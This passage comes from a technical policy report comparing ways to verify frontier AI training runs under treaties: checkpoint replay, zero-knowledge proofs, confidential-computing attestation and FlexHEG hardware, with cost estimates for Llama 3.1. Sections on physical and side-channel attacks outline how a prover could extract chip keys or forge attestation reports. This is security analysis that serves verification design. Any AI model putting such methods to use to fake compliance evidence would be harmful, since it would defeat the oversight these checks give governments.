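Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential computing blocks this, so data for another server has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU, and adding processor threads did not make it faster.

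A rough calculation shows why this could matter. If one copy of Llama 3.1 is split across 128 GPUs, each GPU has gradients for about 3.2 billion weights, or 6.3 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Each GPU has to send about twice that amount to combine its gradients with those from the other copies. This takes at least 1.3 seconds at the measured speed, compared with about five seconds for a whole training step with the GPUs at half their peak speed. The actual delay depends on how much of this exchange can happen while the GPUs are computing.

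A new standard called TDISP should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the trusted environment, but it depends on hardware and drivers that were not yet available for the tested system. Nvidia also disables its detailed timing and profiling tools in confidential mode, because their output could reveal secrets. Engineers use these tools to find out why a large run is slow, and slowdown figures don't account for this drawback.

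### Whom both sides have to trust

A signature is only as reliable as the people who control the chip and its keys. Four parties could make a false report look genuine:

- The designer could build a hidden weakness into the chip.
- The manufacturer could alter the circuit or copy the secret keys.
- Whoever signs the firmware could approve a version that measures software falsely.
- Whoever holds the vendor's certificate key could certify a signing key outside any chip.

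Gloria Z considers the last of these the hardest to accept, because the holder could sign reports about any software without owning a chip. Nvidia's system also depends on the CPU's report, so the verifier has to trust Intel or AMD too, both of which are American companies like Nvidia.

Suppose China wants to verify a training run in the United States on American-made chips. The American government might be able to pressure the chip vendor into certifying false keys, and the Chinese verifier would still see valid signatures. If the United States verifies a run in China on the same chips, China has to worry that they might leak its secrets or stop working on American orders. Free Times reports that Chinese scepticism grew out of a rebuke Nvidia faced in 2025, after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. If the chips were Chinese-made, the two countries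 would swap positions and the problem would remain.

Inspecting the design may not settle such doubts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the US National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards in ways that were hard to spot. They think physical protections would be even harder to check, because the methods for proving them secure are less established.

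### Attacks with physical access

Cloud customers use trusted execution mainly to protect their data from the cloud company's software and staff. They can usually assume that guards and cameras will stop an employee from tampering with the machines. But in a verification agreement, the prover owns the building and has an incentive to break the chip's protection.

Gloria Z explains that designers originally built trusted hardware to resist hostile software. But someone with access to the machine can extract secret keys by placing a device on the connection between the processor and its memory, or by exploiting predictable patterns in the encrypted data. A prover who extracted a chip's signing key could sign reports about software that the chip never ran.

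A cloud customer may find that risk acceptable, but a rival state needs protection against such attacks. Gloria Z describes this kind of key extraction as fairly easy for a state that is party to a treaty. Guards at the site, as in Cankaya's design, would make extraction harder, but then the evidence would depend on inspectors as well as chips.

One stolen key may not be enough to fake a whole frontier training run. Each key belongs to one chip, so a verifier with a register of chips might notice one of them signing for far more work than it could do. To avoid detection, the prover would have to extract keys from many servers. It could gain much more by stealing the vendor's certificate key, which would let it certify as many nonexistent chips as it needed.

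Some attacks need no physical access. Researchers broke earlier Intel protections by exploiting how processors guess which instructions come next, and by changing the chip's voltage to cause calculation errors. Vendors could patch these flaws, but fixing others involves trade-offs. The counters that record a processor's activity can reveal secrets, but a verifier might want to use them to check how much computing the chip did.

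MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a description of research projects in a training programme for AI safety researchers, includes the question of what an attacker with physical access can achieve. Answering it will require tests on complete training systems, with thousands of chips and encrypted connections, as well as on individual processors.

### The case for and against relying on these chips

The verifier checks signatures and compares hashes, which takes little compute and is largely automatic. It can do this continuously instead of waiting for an audit. In principle, the log covers every segment, and no rival's computer has to handle the weights or data. Training also slows only modestly on the newest hardware, at least within one server.

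Developers also have commercial reasons to improve the technology. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use trusted environments in AI services to show customers that the company cannot read their data. An auditor could check the same kind of reports that a customer's app checks. Gloria Z hopes governments can build on these systems instead of persuading companies to install something new.

But a company that wants to reassure its customers gains little by spending more to keep out foreign governments. It can sell a useful product that relies on a chip vendor no rival state would trust. Commercial demand may therefore lead companies to fix many software faults without settling who controls the keys.

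Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that hardware is hard to audit, and recommends open chip designs. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security circuits, show that companies will cooperate on such components. With an open design, experts from several countries can look for mistakes and backdoors, but they still need evidence that the factory followed the design they examined. A law could instead require vendors to show closed designs to independent experts in confidence. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but a foreign state would have less reason to trust the choice of experts.

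The software may be just as hard to examine. A confidential virtual machine normally includes an operating system, and a flaw in it could let an attacker disable the checks after start-up. Developers can remove unnecessary features, but they still need the software that controls the GPUs. Chips also last for years, and if a signature scheme built into the hardware became insecure, the owner might have to replace the chips.

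Gloria Z argues that a trusted program can enforce safety rules without showing users' conversations to the company or the government. That privacy depends on who may change the rules and whether outsiders can see the change, because whoever decides which programs may run could later approve one that collects conversations. The chip would attest to that program just as accurately.

### Lucid Computing's use of existing chips

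Lucid Computing, an American start-up, is building software for trusted environments on existing processors. According to Free Times, the software can confirm whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, and send out only a yes or no. This would help a verifier check that a data centre approved for inference was not secretly training a model. That is simpler than verifying how a declared training run produced its weights.

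Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes the AI Passport, Lucid Computing's receipt for each inference. The receipt identifies the model and contains the chip's attestation and the results of policy checks. The system uses Intel's TDX with Nvidia GPUs and a register of chips. Lucid Computing raised $13 million in November 2026 and plans to spend part of it on a verification cluster and first installations with AI laboratories and public bodies.

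Lucid also measures where a chip is. Several servers in known places send it messages and time its signed replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after t seconds shows that the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after two milliseconds, for example, puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method shows where the signing key is, which is not necessarily where the training took place if someone has extracted the key.

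Lucid's researchers acknowledge that the system cannot find unregistered chips. Nexithon Technologies notes that the guarantees are strongest when one operator controls the whole system. That suits Lucid, which rents out its own computing capacity, but a state would have reason to be cautious about a verifier that also ran the machines.

### FlexHEG: a second processor that watches the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would use new hardware designed for verification. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count the chip's operations and hash the training data. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

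This design addresses two weaknesses of ordinary confidential computing. A second virtual machine could not hide work from a processor that monitors the whole chip, and an attacker would have to get through the enclosure to reach the hardware. The guarantee processor could also enforce a rule directly, for example by stopping a run at an agreed compute limit. That would give more power to whoever approves the rules, so the proposal includes ways to divide this authority among governments.

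Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival states could each supply a guarantee processor. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to let a false report through. Both states would still need to trust the part that compares the outputs, which they could protect with two nested enclosures, one made by each state. The design resembles the duplicate computers in Cankaya's evaluation environment, but every AI chip would need its own set.

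The factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and taking some of them apart. If an attacker slips n altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 altered devices, P is about 63 percent. For the 16,384 chips of a run like Llama 3.1, it is over 99.9999 percent, provided that testing an altered device reveals the alteration. Sampling offers little protection against an attacker who wants to steal a model, since a single compromised device may be enough.

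There is no working prototype of the full design. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. The designers expect that early versions may have to be less secure and check simpler rules.

A cheaper alternative is to use existing chips, since the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory use. Ansari considers these counters suitable for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but weak against an adversary. Nvidia built them for debugging, and the firmware can access them.

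### How long new hardware would take

Confidential computing is already on sale, so a developer with suitable chips could begin producing attested logs once someone had written and tested the software. New governance hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips had the feature, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect special verification chips to take six to ten years.

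The two ranges overlap, although they refer to different designs. In the more optimistic estimate, owners spend at least half the wait replacing their old chips after development ends. An agreement that covered only new data centres could start earlier, but it would need a register of older AI chips and some other way to check them. Aarne and Petrie expect any system based on FlexHEG to need such a register.

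Delay could also make the hardware harder to introduce. Only a few companies can now make the most advanced chips, so a small number of governments could require a new security feature in nearly all of them. Ansari warns that this concentration may weaken in roughly the time the hardware would take to develop and spread.

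## The three routes applied to the same frontier run

The training run of Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test case because its size is public, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite published estimates that the run cost $60 million to $120 million. Nobody has verified it by any of the three routes, so the totals below are new calculations based on published measurements and assumptions.

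### The assumptions

- The model has 405 billion weights. By the formula 6 × P × D it processed 15.6 trillion tokens, in about a million steps of 16 million tokens each.
- Each H100 ran at 40 percent of its peak speed, which is about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. The run then took 27 million GPU-hours, or 68 days, and one step took six seconds.
- The run cost $100 million, or about $3.75 per GPU-hour.
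- Storage costs $50 per terabyte.
- The verifier wants a 99 percent chance of catching a prover who falsified 1 percent of the run, which takes 459 random checks.

If the GPUs had run at half their peak speed, training would have taken 21 million GPU-hours, and the overhead of a proof relative to training would be about 25 percent higher.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues based their count of hardware faults on an estimate of 10 million GPU-hours. That is too low for this run, because each chip would have had to exceed its peak speed to finish in that time. At the fault rates they cite, 27 million GPU-hours would produce 270 to 2,700 faults instead of 100 to 1,000.

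### Replaying a sample

Suppose the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every ten minutes. For 10,000 checkpoints, the weights alone take up 8.1 petabytes. Full checkpoints, at 4.9 terabytes each, take up 49 petabytes and cost $2.4 million to store. Writing them is easy, since each of the 2,048 servers saves only about 4 megabytes per second on average.

Replaying 459 of the 10,000 segments takes 1.2 million GPU-hours, which cost $4.6 million. A cluster of 1,024 H100s would finish in about 50 days. In Cankaya's small evaluation environment, with 72 chips per party, the same replay would take almost two years. If three parties each replay every chosen segment, the cost triples to about $14 million.

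More checkpoints make each replay shorter but cost more to store. With N segments, the combined cost is

sN + kC / N

where s is the cost of storing one checkpoint, k is the number of checks and C is the cost of the training run. The total is lowest when N = √(kC/s), which is about 13,700 segments here. Storage and replay by one cluster would then cost $6.7 million, barely less than the $7.0 million for 10,000 segments.

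Deterministic training adds between $1.6 million and $8.2 million, or more with tensor parallelism. Replay by a single cluster therefore costs roughly 9 to 15 percent as much as the run itself.

Hardware faults may be a bigger problem than the price. If every fault changed the weights, 2.6 to 23 percent of the segments would contain one, so 12 to 107 of the 459 replays would fail even with an honest prover. The verifier's own chips would make errors at a similar rate, but the verifier could find those by repeating the calculation.

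### Proving every step

The best published speed for proving a very large model comes from FlashProve. As Solberg reports, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, and each token uses 16.15 billion weights. The time per weight and token is

1 / (111 × 16.15 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.56 × 10⁻¹² seconds

or 0.56 picoseconds. For the forward passes of the whole Llama run, this gives

405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10¹² seconds

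or about 980 million GPU-hours. The backward pass triples this to about 2.9 billion GPU-hours. That is 110 times as much as the training itself. It would cost $11 billion and keep the original 16,384 chips busy for 20 years.

The ratio is higher than the 72 FlashProve reports because FlashProve compares its prover with an inference program that uses the chips less efficiently than a large training run does.

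Solberg's own system, Sable, gives a similar result for dense models. Its times for a model with 32 billion weights are 0.48 to 0.76 picoseconds per weight and token, on a newer GPU and with texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Attention accounts for about half of the work at that length, but takes little work within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. A secret training run would also need proofs that hide the weights, which Sable's do not.

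Repeating FlashProve's commitment to the weights at every step would take 650,000 GPU-hours (74 years on one machine), which is only 0.02 percent of the proof's total. The optimizer's square roots and divisions should also be a small part of the total, because a step updates each weight once but uses it in about 48 million multiplications.

The verifier could not check the proofs one by one. FlashProve's proofs take up 18.78 megabytes per 1,024 tokens, so the forward passes alone would produce about 290 petabytes of proofs. Help Net Security reports that checking one proof takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so checking them all that way would take 89 million hours. The prover would have to merge the proofs through recursion. In Sable, checking a proof of 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million hash operations, and proving each operation takes 2.8 microseconds. The hashing in the first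 round of recursion would therefore add about 12 seconds to the 92.5 seconds the proof already takes.

A factor of 110 is still far too high, but much lower than earlier estimates. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a full proof of training would have an overhead factor of about 500,000. Most of the difference comes from faster proofs of integer arithmetic, but nobody has trained a frontier model in the arithmetic these proofs require.

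### Proving sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about 7,200 GPU-hours. Training takes 27 GPU-hours per step, so the proof would take about 270 times as much GPU time as the step, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. At FlashProve's speed, an integer proof of every entry would take about 3,000 GPU-hours. Proving the exact floating-point calculation makes sense only because the verifier asks for so few steps.

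Proofs of 459 full steps would take 3.3 million GPU-hours, or 12 percent of the training compute. At the slower speed that Yoon and colleagues' results imply, they would take 53 to 63 percent. The mix of challenges that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend would take only 0.33 percent. Deterministic training and hashing add 2 to 10 percent with either approach.

These proofs also cover less of the run than replay does. If one step in the run is false, 459 replays have a 4.6 percent chance of including it, because each replayed segment contains 100 steps. The chance is 0.05 percent with 459 proofs, which each cover one step.

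### Attesting the run

At the 13 percent slowdown measured on eight B200s, confidential computing would add $13 million to the cost of the Llama run. Traffic between servers could add as much as 1.3 seconds to each six-second step if none of it overlapped with the computation, which would bring the total slowdown to about 35 percent. This assumes enough B200s to finish in the same 68 days.

The original H100s would have slowed down much more, because data moving between chips in a server would have to go through the CPU. Suppose each of the model's 126 layers was split across the eight chips of one server, 16 servers held one copy of the model, and 16,384 16-bit numbers per token passed between layers. Every chip would have to send about 230 gigabytes per step to combine partial results. At the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured on the encrypted path, this would take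 23 seconds, nearly four times as long as a whole step normally takes. Attestation with only a modest slowdown is therefore possible only on chips newer than those that trained the model.

### The five measures

| Measure | Replay | Full proof | Proof of sampled steps | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to prover, measured | 1.6–8.2% slowdown, 7 billion weights, 8 H100s | 0.56 picoseconds per weight and token, inference only | Same slowdown as for replay | 13% slowdown, 41 billion weights, 8 B200s |
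| Cost to prover, calculated or projected for this run | 4–11%, including storage | About 110 times the run | 2–10%, plus 0.3–12% for proofs | 13–35%, on B200s |
| Work for verifier, measured | None at this scale | 17 seconds per 1,024 tokens, inference only | None | None at this scale |
| Work for verifier, calculated or projected for this run | 1.2 million GPU-hours per cluster | Less than a second, with recursion | Milliseconds per proof | Seconds for the signatures |
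| Whom each side must trust | Inspectors, and its own computer in the secure environment | The proof software, and taps to link the proof to the chips | The proof software and the tap | The chip's designer, factory and key holders |
| Floating-point differences | Fixed order, or a tolerance | Training must use the prover's integer arithmetic | Fixed order and exact rules for each chip | No effect |
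| Scale: largest training test | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning | 13 billion weights, one fine-tuning step at a time | No prototype | About 43 billion weights, 8 GPUs |

The cost estimates for replay and attestation overlap, and both extrapolate from eight GPUs to thousands. The clearest difference is that replay requires the verifier to do a lot of computing, while attestation puts almost the whole cost on the prover.

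### Larger runs and mixtures of experts

Storage and replay take up a smaller share of a larger budget. If a run costs ten times as much and its model has three times as many weights, storage and replay cost 5.5 times as much under the formula above, so their share falls from 6.7 to 3.7 percent. A full proof costs about 110 times as much as training, whatever the size of the run.

Mixtures of experts reverse this advantage, because the prover has to store all the weights even though each token uses only a few of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, which has roughly a trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active for each token. Training such a model on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 would cost about $8 million, but each full checkpoint would take 12 terabytes. Even with the best number of segments, storage and replay would cost about 37 percent as much as the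 training. Reusing the disks after the audit would lower the developer's costs.

Rounding errors are also harder to handle in mixture-of-experts models. A tiny difference can send a token to another expert, which changes the result far more than the rounding error itself. A tolerance would have to allow for these larger changes, so replaying these models requires exact agreement even more than replaying dense ones does.

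The evidence on proofs for mixture-of-experts models is mixed. FlashProve works on one with 400 billion weights, larger than any dense model in the published tests. But Solberg found that proving 4,096 tokens took 84.7 seconds for a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active weights, only 30 percent less than the 121.8 seconds for a dense model with 32 billion, although the mixture used about a tenth as many weights per token. FlashProve needs 6 to 11 times less time per active weight than Sable does on its mixture of experts. One likely reason is that FlashProve proves 24 texts together, so more tokens share each expert. Training batches are much larger, which should help further.

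Attestation has the best evidence here because it is the only route that anyone has measured on mixture-of-experts training. The slowdown was 11 percent, slightly less than for the dense model. The test used a single server, whereas a model with a trillion weights would spread its experts over many servers and send tokens between them over the slower encrypted path.

### Reinforcement learning

In large-scale reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers while others update the weights. If the two groups do not wait for each other, an answer may come from weights that are several updates old. The prover then has to record the version of the weights that produced each answer, the answer's random seed and score, and the order in which answers entered the updates. Without this record, nobody can reconstruct the run, because the order depended on which chip finished first.

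A verifier with the record can check an update by replaying it in the usual way. The verifier can also check an answer with less computation than it took to generate, because the text already exists and all its tokens can be processed in parallel. Reproducing the answer exactly is difficult because a rounding difference can change one token and, as Solberg points out, that change alters every later token. A verifier who instead accepts any plausible token gives the prover some freedom to choose its training data.

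Sable comes closest to proving the writing stage. It proves every token of an answer, the rule for when to stop, and the random choices made from a fixed seed. FlashProve does not check random choices. A complete proof would also need to cover the scores and the updates, which neither system attempts.

Attestation probably works best here, because the chips can log answers and updates as they happen, without anyone having to reproduce the timing. With the right settings, confidential computing barely slows inference on a single B200, so generating answers inside a trusted environment should add little overhead. But this evidence is indirect, because nobody has published a measurement of attested reinforcement learning at scale. The programs that run and score the model's answers would also need approval.

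### Training across several sites

Replay becomes easier if the sites work separately most of the time. If eight sites train on their own data and combine their results every 100 steps, the verifier can replay just one site's part of a segment. 459 of these checks take 0.57 percent of the training compute instead of 4.6 percent. However, a full checkpoint would grow from 4.9 to about 28 terabytes, because each site has its own optimizer averages.

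Attestation also fits this arrangement, since each site can sign its own log and the verifier can join the logs wherever the sites combine their weights. Sites that rarely exchange data would lose little time to encryption. These arguments are based on how the methods work, not on tests, and they do not apply if the sites are so tightly connected that they behave like one cluster. Sampled-step proofs fit this arrangement least well, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet worked out how to combine network taps at different sites.

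### What would fail if public-key cryptography broke

Public-key cryptography lets a chip sign a report with a secret key and lets anyone check the signature with the matching public key. The common systems, RSA and elliptic curves, are safe only if nobody can calculate the secret key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could calculate it.

Attestation would suffer most. If the vendor used one of these systems, an attacker could calculate the vendor's certificate key and certify chips that do not exist. Old reports would remain trustworthy only if the verifier had received them, or a hash of them, before the break. The prover's secrets would also be at risk, because someone who had recorded encrypted traffic could decrypt it years later. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports a warning from the US National Security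 Agency (NSA) that attackers already collect data for this purpose.

Some zero-knowledge proofs would fail as well. Solberg notes that zkLLM's short proofs use a commitment based on pairings, which are operations on elliptic curves. A prover who could break the curve could forge a proof of a false statement. Sable and FlashProve instead use Merkle trees and error-correcting codes, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also use hash-based proofs. Known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken RSA, and longer hashes can restore the lost security.

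Hash-based designs differ in which hash functions they rely on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use both Poseidon and SHA-256, whereas Solberg uses only BLAKE3, a general-purpose hash function, and accepts more work in recursion to avoid relying on a second one.

Replay depends mainly on hashes and Merkle roots. Network taps may sign their records, but the two sides could deliver those records by hand or protect them with a shared secret key. Replay would therefore still work without signatures, with small changes, but the version of sampled-step proofs that relies on signed reports from network cards would not.

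### The announcements of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed mathematical results about lattices, the structures behind the main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on 30 November by a group of cryptographers, describes the main claim as a faster quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. For a lattice of fixed rank and growing degree n, its running time is

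n^O(log n)

which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected any attack to.

The result matters for very large n, but the current standards for exchanging keys (ML-KEM) and for signatures (ML-DSA) both keep n at 256. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions this way. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that no practical attack exists.

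On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to them. Rumours that AI had broken RSA remain unconfirmed, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a separate paper of 23 November described a more efficient quantum attack on RSA, but the attack still needs a powerful quantum computer.

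None of these announcements breaks attestation today, but they make it riskier to base a long-lasting agreement on keys that nobody can replace. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the parts of chips where attestation starts) "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime".

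Choosing a new algorithm is not simple either. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains that the NSA requires ML-DSA for signatures in national security systems. ML-DSA belongs to the structured-lattice family that Anthropic studied. CIRG encourages systems that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For example, a chip could sign each report with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, so an attacker would have to break both to forge a report.

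## Why most treaty proposals choose replay

AI treaty proposals usually include replay, but few make it the main check. Most use it to check what a country has declared, and rely on inspectors, sensors or informants to find what the country has left out. Some of the reasons for choosing replay are sound. Others apply equally to proofs of randomly chosen training steps, and the argument from cost has weakened since 2025.

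### What each proposal relies on

| Proposal | Main evidence | Use of replay |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Weight snapshots that chips store and inspectors read | Tests the training history behind each snapshot |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Chip tracking, inspections, a register of chip use | One of several ways to check the register |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Six separate layers of verification | One check within the layer that uses power meters and similar sensors |
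| Cankaya's draft design, 2026 | Network taps and an isolated environment | The main check |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026 | Zero-knowledge proofs and a network tap | The prover reruns the chosen steps itself |
| FlexHEG | A second processor beside each AI chip | None required |

Scher and Thiergart discuss replay under only one of their three goals, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. A verifier would rerun parts of the declared work in a data centre that every party trusts, which they call "a tall order". They find limiting the data connections of a group of chips especially promising instead. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange text with users but could not send gradients to other groups fast enough to train a large model with them.

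By a rough calculation, one megabyte per second is enough for about 250,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, but sending one uncompressed set of gradients for a model with 405 billion weights would take more than nine days. The limit would have less effect on training methods that rarely exchange data. It gives no information about code or data, so it suits a ban on large training runs better than a rule about how a permitted run must proceed. Scher and Thiergart also want early work on chips that can run models but not train them.

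Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, describe six layers that could each verify compliance largely independently. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. None of the six is a cryptographic proof. Replay is used alongside the sensors. The verifier estimates from the sensors how much computing the chips did in total, uses replay to confirm that the declared work is genuine, and compares the declared amount with the total.

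A more drastic draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The coalition would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. Replay could confirm the size of declared runs, but inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chips to rule out undeclared runs above the limit.

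Other publications describe a range of methods and don't focus on replay. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists hardware reports, whistleblower protection, and audit trails that may use cryptography. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls the three complementary. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that several of the most detailed designs use replay, almost always with other methods, which is weaker than the usual claim.

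### Why replay cannot verify a treaty alone

Baker and colleagues explain the need for other methods by dividing verification into four tasks. The verifier must establish that:

- the prover really did the work it declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the known data centres did no large undeclared work;
- there are no hidden data centres large enough to matter.

Replay checks whether the declaration is accurate. The replay cluster can also test for compliance, but it cannot find an undeclared data centre.

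A country that wants to cheat will look for the task that the verifier performs worst. If Pᵢ is the chance of detecting a violation through task i, the chance for the whole system is therefore roughly

P = min(P₁, P₂, P₃, P₄)

Suppose replay would expose a false declaration with 99 percent probability, but inspectors would find a hidden data centre with only 30 percent probability. The country would build the hidden data centre, and better replay would make no difference. Adding a whistleblower programme that independently had a 50 percent chance of exposing the site would raise the chance of detection to

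1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.5) = 65 percent

The gain would be smaller if the same precautions defeated both methods, for example if the country employed only a few closely watched people at the site.

### Using chips that already exist

Replay can use equipment separate from the prover's AI chips, so a treaty would not have to wait for new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

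This is a strong argument against methods that require new chips, but it does not favour replay over every alternative. The sampled proofs of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also run on existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, although nobody has built the complete device. Shavit's scheme, however, combines replay with firmware protections that many older chips lack.

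Replay also needs a lot of new equipment before it can support a treaty. To account for nearly all computing, the verifier might need a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which could mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room to hide undeclared work. Tapping the connections between individual chips is even harder, because Nvidia's links are proprietary and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. A single tap could also have to store a terabyte of data every second.

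*Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and reaches a similarly mixed conclusion, that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements but others would require major investment in equipment.

### The cost of proofs

When researchers wrote the earlier treaty proposals, producing a zero-knowledge proof of a large training run seemed far too expensive. In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that it would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

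At that price, checking even a small sample would have been infeasible. The table applies the estimate to a million-step run that costs $100 million, and compares that estimate with the factor of 110 calculated from FlashProve's published speed.

| What the prover proves | At 500,000 times the training cost | At 110 times the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | $50 trillion | $11 billion |
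| One step | $50 million | $11,000 |
| 459 random steps | $23 billion | $5 million |

A full proof is unaffordable in both columns. But replay checks only a sample of the run, so it is fairer to compare it with proving a sample. With the newer figure, though not the older one, proving 459 steps would cost about as much as replaying 459 segments on one cluster, which is $4.6 million. Replay would still cover more of the run for that money, because a segment is longer than a step.

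The lower figure assumes training in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for the GPU's own arithmetic, but it does not exist yet. A treaty negotiator could still reasonably prefer replay in 2026, mainly because nobody has demonstrated a suitable proof. However, the 2025 estimate is no longer a good reason to rule out proofs of selected steps.

### No vendor that both rivals trust

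Attestation spares the verifier most of the computing, but requires both sides to trust the chip that signs the report. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips deserve this trust, even setting aside which countries their makers come from. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and the underlying security circuits. Hardware security experts told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products before release.

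Commercial pressure makes this hard to fix. When the same chip trains models and reports on the training, a stronger security feature may slow the chip or delay its sale. A separate verification device avoids this conflict, so its designers can keep it simple, accept slow performance and choose suppliers that the verifier trusts.

Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent for electronics that both sides must trust. When a computer reduces secret warhead measurements to a yes or no, the country that owns the warhead must be sure that the computer leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to display "yes". The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and other groups continued afterwards, but no arms-control treaty has yet used it to confirm a warhead.

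That outcome suggests that agreement on jointly trusted electronics could take a long time, even for devices far simpler than an AI chip. It does not show that such electronics are impossible, because politics also contributed.

Replay lets the verifier bring its own computers, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the "trusted cluster" that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines. The prover controls an outer room around them, where it can block radio waves, monitor every cable and search people for storage devices as they leave. This lets each side protect what it cares about most without having to trust the other's chips.

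The verifier still has to choose a type of chip. Chips of the prover's type may have a hidden flaw, but if the verifier uses its own type, the prover has to adapt its code. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so imitation would work only for very small tests. American export controls might also prevent a Chinese verifier from obtaining the chips on which an American company trained its model.

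### New questions after the run

Replay gives the verifier's software access to the code, data and checkpoints, so auditors can react to what they find. If a segment contains an unusual block of data, they can write a test for it that nobody planned before the run. A zero-knowledge proof covers only a statement that the two sides have already written down, and with trusted execution, the signed log contains only what its program was built to record.

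Baker and colleagues compare three ways to organise such an audit. Software with fixed tests reveals the least information, but its designers have to foresee every way of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on suspicions, but they need to see intermediate results, which may contain secrets. The prover could limit the size of those results or, in an extreme case, physically isolate auditors who agree to it. AI auditors could investigate inside the secure cluster and have their memories wiped afterwards, but it isn't clear when they will be reliable enough.

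The two sides could also agree in advance on how far an investigation may go. After an ambiguous result, the verifier might ask for clarification, then take more samples from the suspicious part of the run. If doubts remained, the prover's own employees could examine the declaration. Foreign inspectors would see code only after that. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Past arms-control agreements used permanent commissions of experts to settle misunderstandings before they became accusations.

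Auditors can recheck old records with better tests only if the treaty requires the prover to keep those records, which could mean storing tens of petabytes of checkpoints for years.

Proofs are more flexible than this comparison may suggest, because a prover that has kept its records could prove a new statement about old data if both sides agreed on the program. But a proof doesn't let an inspector look through the material without knowing in advance what to look for. Such a search would be as useful to a spy as to an honest inspector, so the prover has good reason to resist it.

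### Deterrence by sampling

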